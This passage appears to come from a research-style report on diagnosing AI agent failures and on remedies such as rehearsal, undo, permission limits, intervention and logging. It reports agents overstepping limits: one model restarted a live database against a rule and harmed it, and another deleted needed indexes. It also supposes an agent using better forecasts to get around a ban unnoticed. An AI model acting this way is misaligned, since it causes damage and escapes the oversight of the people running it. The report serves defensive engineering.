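The usual remedy for an interpretation error is to have ordinary software track the state. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their belief-tracking module on the "tiger" puzzle, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The module gives the model only the current probabilities. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. The agent hears a sound that correctly indicates the tiger's location 85% of the time, and it can listen again for a 1-point penalty.

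After one sound, opening a door is a bad bet:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points

After two sounds that agree, the agent can be 97% sure which door is safe, and opening that door earns about 6.7 points on average. When GPT-4o had only the latest sound, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games and succeeded in 32 (80%). It did the same when it kept a written description of its belief. With the module's probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and succeeded in 38 games (95%).

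The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists six alternative methods and a replication on an open model, but the researchers tested only two of the six and did not run the replication, as they acknowledge later in the paper. The same set-up with the module succeeded in only 84% of a separate batch of 25 games. On the larger task, a simulated cyberattack on six machines, the differences in score could easily be due to chance, and the version with written descriptions had the highest average.

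It is also uncertain which kind of failure the module fixed. If an agent knows it is only 85% sure and opens a door anyway, that is a decision failure. The numbers may have helped by making the risk harder to overlook.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested whether agents use an accurate record when they have one. The agent carried out purchasing projects in which a user asked for steps one at a time, cancelled some and mentioned others again after they were finished. The agent was supposed to do each step once unless the user ordered a repeat. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, without reasoning at each turn, handled a whole project correctly.

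| What the agent had | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% |
| An exact checklist of the steps and their status | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, and software that refused forbidden steps | 98% |

In one project, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. The record was already perfect, so a better one would not have helped. The file-lock agents similarly ignored a correct table. The increase from 55% to 84% is harder to interpret because the instruction also specified which step the user meant. When the model reasoned at every turn, the differences between the methods became much smaller.

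### Rehearsal on a copy

A rehearsal can reveal a wrong forecast before it does any damage. The most detailed recent test is PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), which calls for some caution because it promotes the vendor's own approach to running databases with AI. The company gave several current models tasks on live PostgreSQL databases under load, and the models' changes caused measurable harm 13 times.

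PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through its own system. In this system, one model proposes a change, an ordinary program tries it on a full working copy of the database, and a second model reviews the results. Only the program can write to the real database. The system blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others, which the company describes as "safe or unclassified".

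The test used past cases that the company already knew, and the company may have designed the system with them in mind. Even ignoring that, 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 99%. Leaving rehearsal to the agent is less promising, since most of the models in Qian and colleagues' experiment did worse with a copy of their environment than without one. PostgresAI's system avoids part of that problem because an ordinary program runs the rehearsal.

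The company's account of what the clones missed is useful even if one doubts its success rate. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because they looked unused on the main database. But a second database that handled reading depended on them and slowed severely. GLM-5.3, acting as the reviewer, approved a dangerous change because the change had run quickly on a small table. A rehearsal gives a good forecast only if the copy resembles the real system in size, traffic and connections.

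Rehearsal also does little about limits the agent ignores. Claude Fable 5.2, which tied for the best score, broke an unstated rule against restarting the database in all five attempts at one task. It harmed the live database in three attempts, and in the other two the rehearsal stopped it only because a threshold the model had set for itself happened to be exceeded.

An agent can also run its own simulation of an action, though much of the benefit in Chen and Chen's experiments seemed to come from reminders of what the agent had already seen. The simulations still had to match the actions, and when the researchers attached them to the wrong actions, Qwen-27B's success fell to 76.1%, lower than without simulation.

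### Actions that can be undone

Being able to undo an action limits the damage from a wrong forecast that no rehearsal caught. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. Restoring a deleted file from a backup can meet all three conditions, but an email that its recipients have read fails the third.

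Undoing one change can also destroy another. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then corrects a different paragraph, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit also removes the colleague's correction. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the versions preserved both people's legitimate work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits.

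The classification sorts 536 tools by how reversible their effects are, so that the harness can request approval before the riskier calls. It is still a draft from a small company. One author, using AI suggestions, reviewed 148 of the ratings and agreed with only 75, usually preferring a stricter rating where they disagreed. The tests do not show that the system reduces harm in real use.

Few systems offer rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes it as the rarest capability it examines, and the ability to reverse effects outside the agent's own memory as even rarer.

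### Training and limits on authority

Decision failures call for changing what the agent chooses or limiting what it can do. In Anthropic's later experiment, extra training on accepting failure reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it. Limiting an agent's actions doesn't require changing the agent. The software in Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiment blocked any forbidden step, whether the agent had misread the checklist or ignored it.

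Such a limit helps only if the rule it enforces is right and the agent would otherwise break it. On a test of airline customer service, software that enforced the airline's policy raised the success rate of the 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model, which rarely broke the policy and failed for other reasons. In another test, the software had to detect whether something in the conversation was the cue for a planned action. It was often wrong, and enforcing its decisions made the smaller model do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

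### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Giving more information to an agent that ignores it wastes effort and may create false confidence. For example, when Anthropic added evidence that Mythos 5's target might be real, the model's statements acknowledged this possibility more often, but its actions hardly changed. An engineer who measured only the statements would have thought the added evidence had fixed the problem.

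Better forecasts make an agent safer only if it would avoid the harm it foresees. If the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, they can make it less safe. Suppose an agent regards a ban on restarting a database as an obstacle. If it forecasts badly, many of its attempts to get around the ban will fail or trigger an alarm, but with better forecasts it can choose an attempt that works and goes unnoticed.

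The opposite mistake is to train an agent to be more careful when the fault is in a tool. If the tool truncates a listing, the agent still won't know what was left out. It may start asking for permission all the time, and every other agent that uses the tool will still get incomplete listings.

Even a correct diagnosis may not identify the best repair. *DAAF* (2026) describes a system that finds the part of an agent responsible for a failure and replaces it. The full system, which had learned from 5,280 test runs what each replacement does, repaired about 63% of failures. A version that had learned only to recognise failures repaired 4%. A repair that helps one model can also harm another, as the *LUMINA* experiments showed.

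### When to step in

Agents correct some errors without outside help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents operating desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the recoveries with clear start and end points took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78. In one run, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later and went back to the airline's page.

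Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18.0% of those in which they corrected some, and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. Correcting only some of the errors therefore seems to achieve little. Correcting every error may not have caused the higher success rate, though, because errors are probably easier to correct in easier tasks.

Duan and colleagues then built a program that predicts, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the program caught 64% of the errors that the agent would not correct, and 28% of its warnings were false alarms. They did not test whether stepping in after a warning improves the outcome. Xiao and colleagues did test one kind of intervention, and their results suggest that interrupting an agent that is doing fine does harm.

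The prediction also doesn't account for how much damage an error can do before the agent notices it. The case for waiting is strongest where actions are easy to undo. An agent that has typed into the wrong box can safely be given three more steps to notice, but waiting isn't safe when an agent is about to erase a database, even if it corrects most of its mistakes.

### Choosing a fix when the cause is uncertain

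An invented example shows how much the benefit of a targeted fix depends on the diagnosis. Suppose that 50 of 100 harmful failures come from observation errors, 30 from forecast errors and 20 from decision failures. A targeted fix prevents 80% of the failures it targets and none of the others. A limit on the agent's permissions prevents 60% of the failures of each kind.

| Measure | Observation (50) | Forecast (30) | Decision (20) | Total prevented |
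|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required read | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Rehearsal | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Training | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Permission limit | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| Permission limit and required read | 46 | 18 | 12 | 76 |

The best targeted fix prevents 40% of the failures and the limit prevents 60%, although the limit is less effective against observation errors. With these numbers, a single targeted fix prevents more failures than the limit only if the kind of error it targets causes more than 75% of them.

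A targeted fix is even harder to justify when the developer is unsure of the cause. Suppose 90 of the 100 failures have the same cause, but the developer is not sure which. The right targeted fix would prevent 72 failures, and a wrong one at most 8. The developer would have to be more than 81% sure of the cause to expect the targeted fix to prevent more failures than the limit. Judge models such as *AgentRx*, which matched the annotators' category in at most two-thirds of runs, are much less reliable than that.

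In the PocketOS case, an access token that worked only in the test environment would have saved the live database, whichever diagnosis is right.

The example leaves out the drawbacks of a limit. Some jobs, such as changing the structure of a live database, can't be done without the permission that makes them dangerous. Requiring human approval also takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack and found that the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading them closely.

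Targeted fixes are therefore still worth having when one cause clearly dominates, when the agent needs broad permissions to do its job, or when the fix is easy to add and unlikely to do harm, like a notice that a listing is incomplete. They can also help the agent finish its task, which limits alone don't do. A limit may stop an agent from deleting the customer orders, but the agent still hasn't cleared the temporary files. Developers can combine the measures, as the last row of the table shows, by setting the limit first and using targeted fixes for the problems that remain.

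### What to log

A developer can diagnose a failure later only if the evidence still exists. Huo and colleagues recommend recording every reasoning step, tool call and observation in a searchable form, indexed by task, date and outcome, and keeping the records at least until the agent's rollout is complete. Telling the four kinds of failure apart requires some further detail:

| What to keep | What it helps to establish |
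|---|---|
| The exact text and images sent to the model at each step | Whether a fact reached the model after any cutting or compaction |
| The tool's full original output | Whether the tool or the harness lost the fact |
| The reasoning written before each action, in full where the provider allows it | What the agent thought the state was and what it expected to happen |
| Each command as the model wrote it and as the computer ran it, including any scripts | Whether the agent's command or other software caused the result |
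| The permissions in force, and any warnings and approvals | Whether the agent knew of a limit and acted against it |
| The state before each risky action, with the model version and settings | Whether the agent fails again when someone corrects one error |

Saved snapshots of a run make experiments possible. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a tool that uses them to replay a run up to a chosen point and then change one thing. The developer has to save the snapshots during the run, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier state of a database after the agent has overwritten it. The snapshots may also let the developer undo the damage.

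Developers should also keep a sample of successful runs for comparison. All these records may contain passwords and customers' data, so developers should store them where the agent can't read or delete them.
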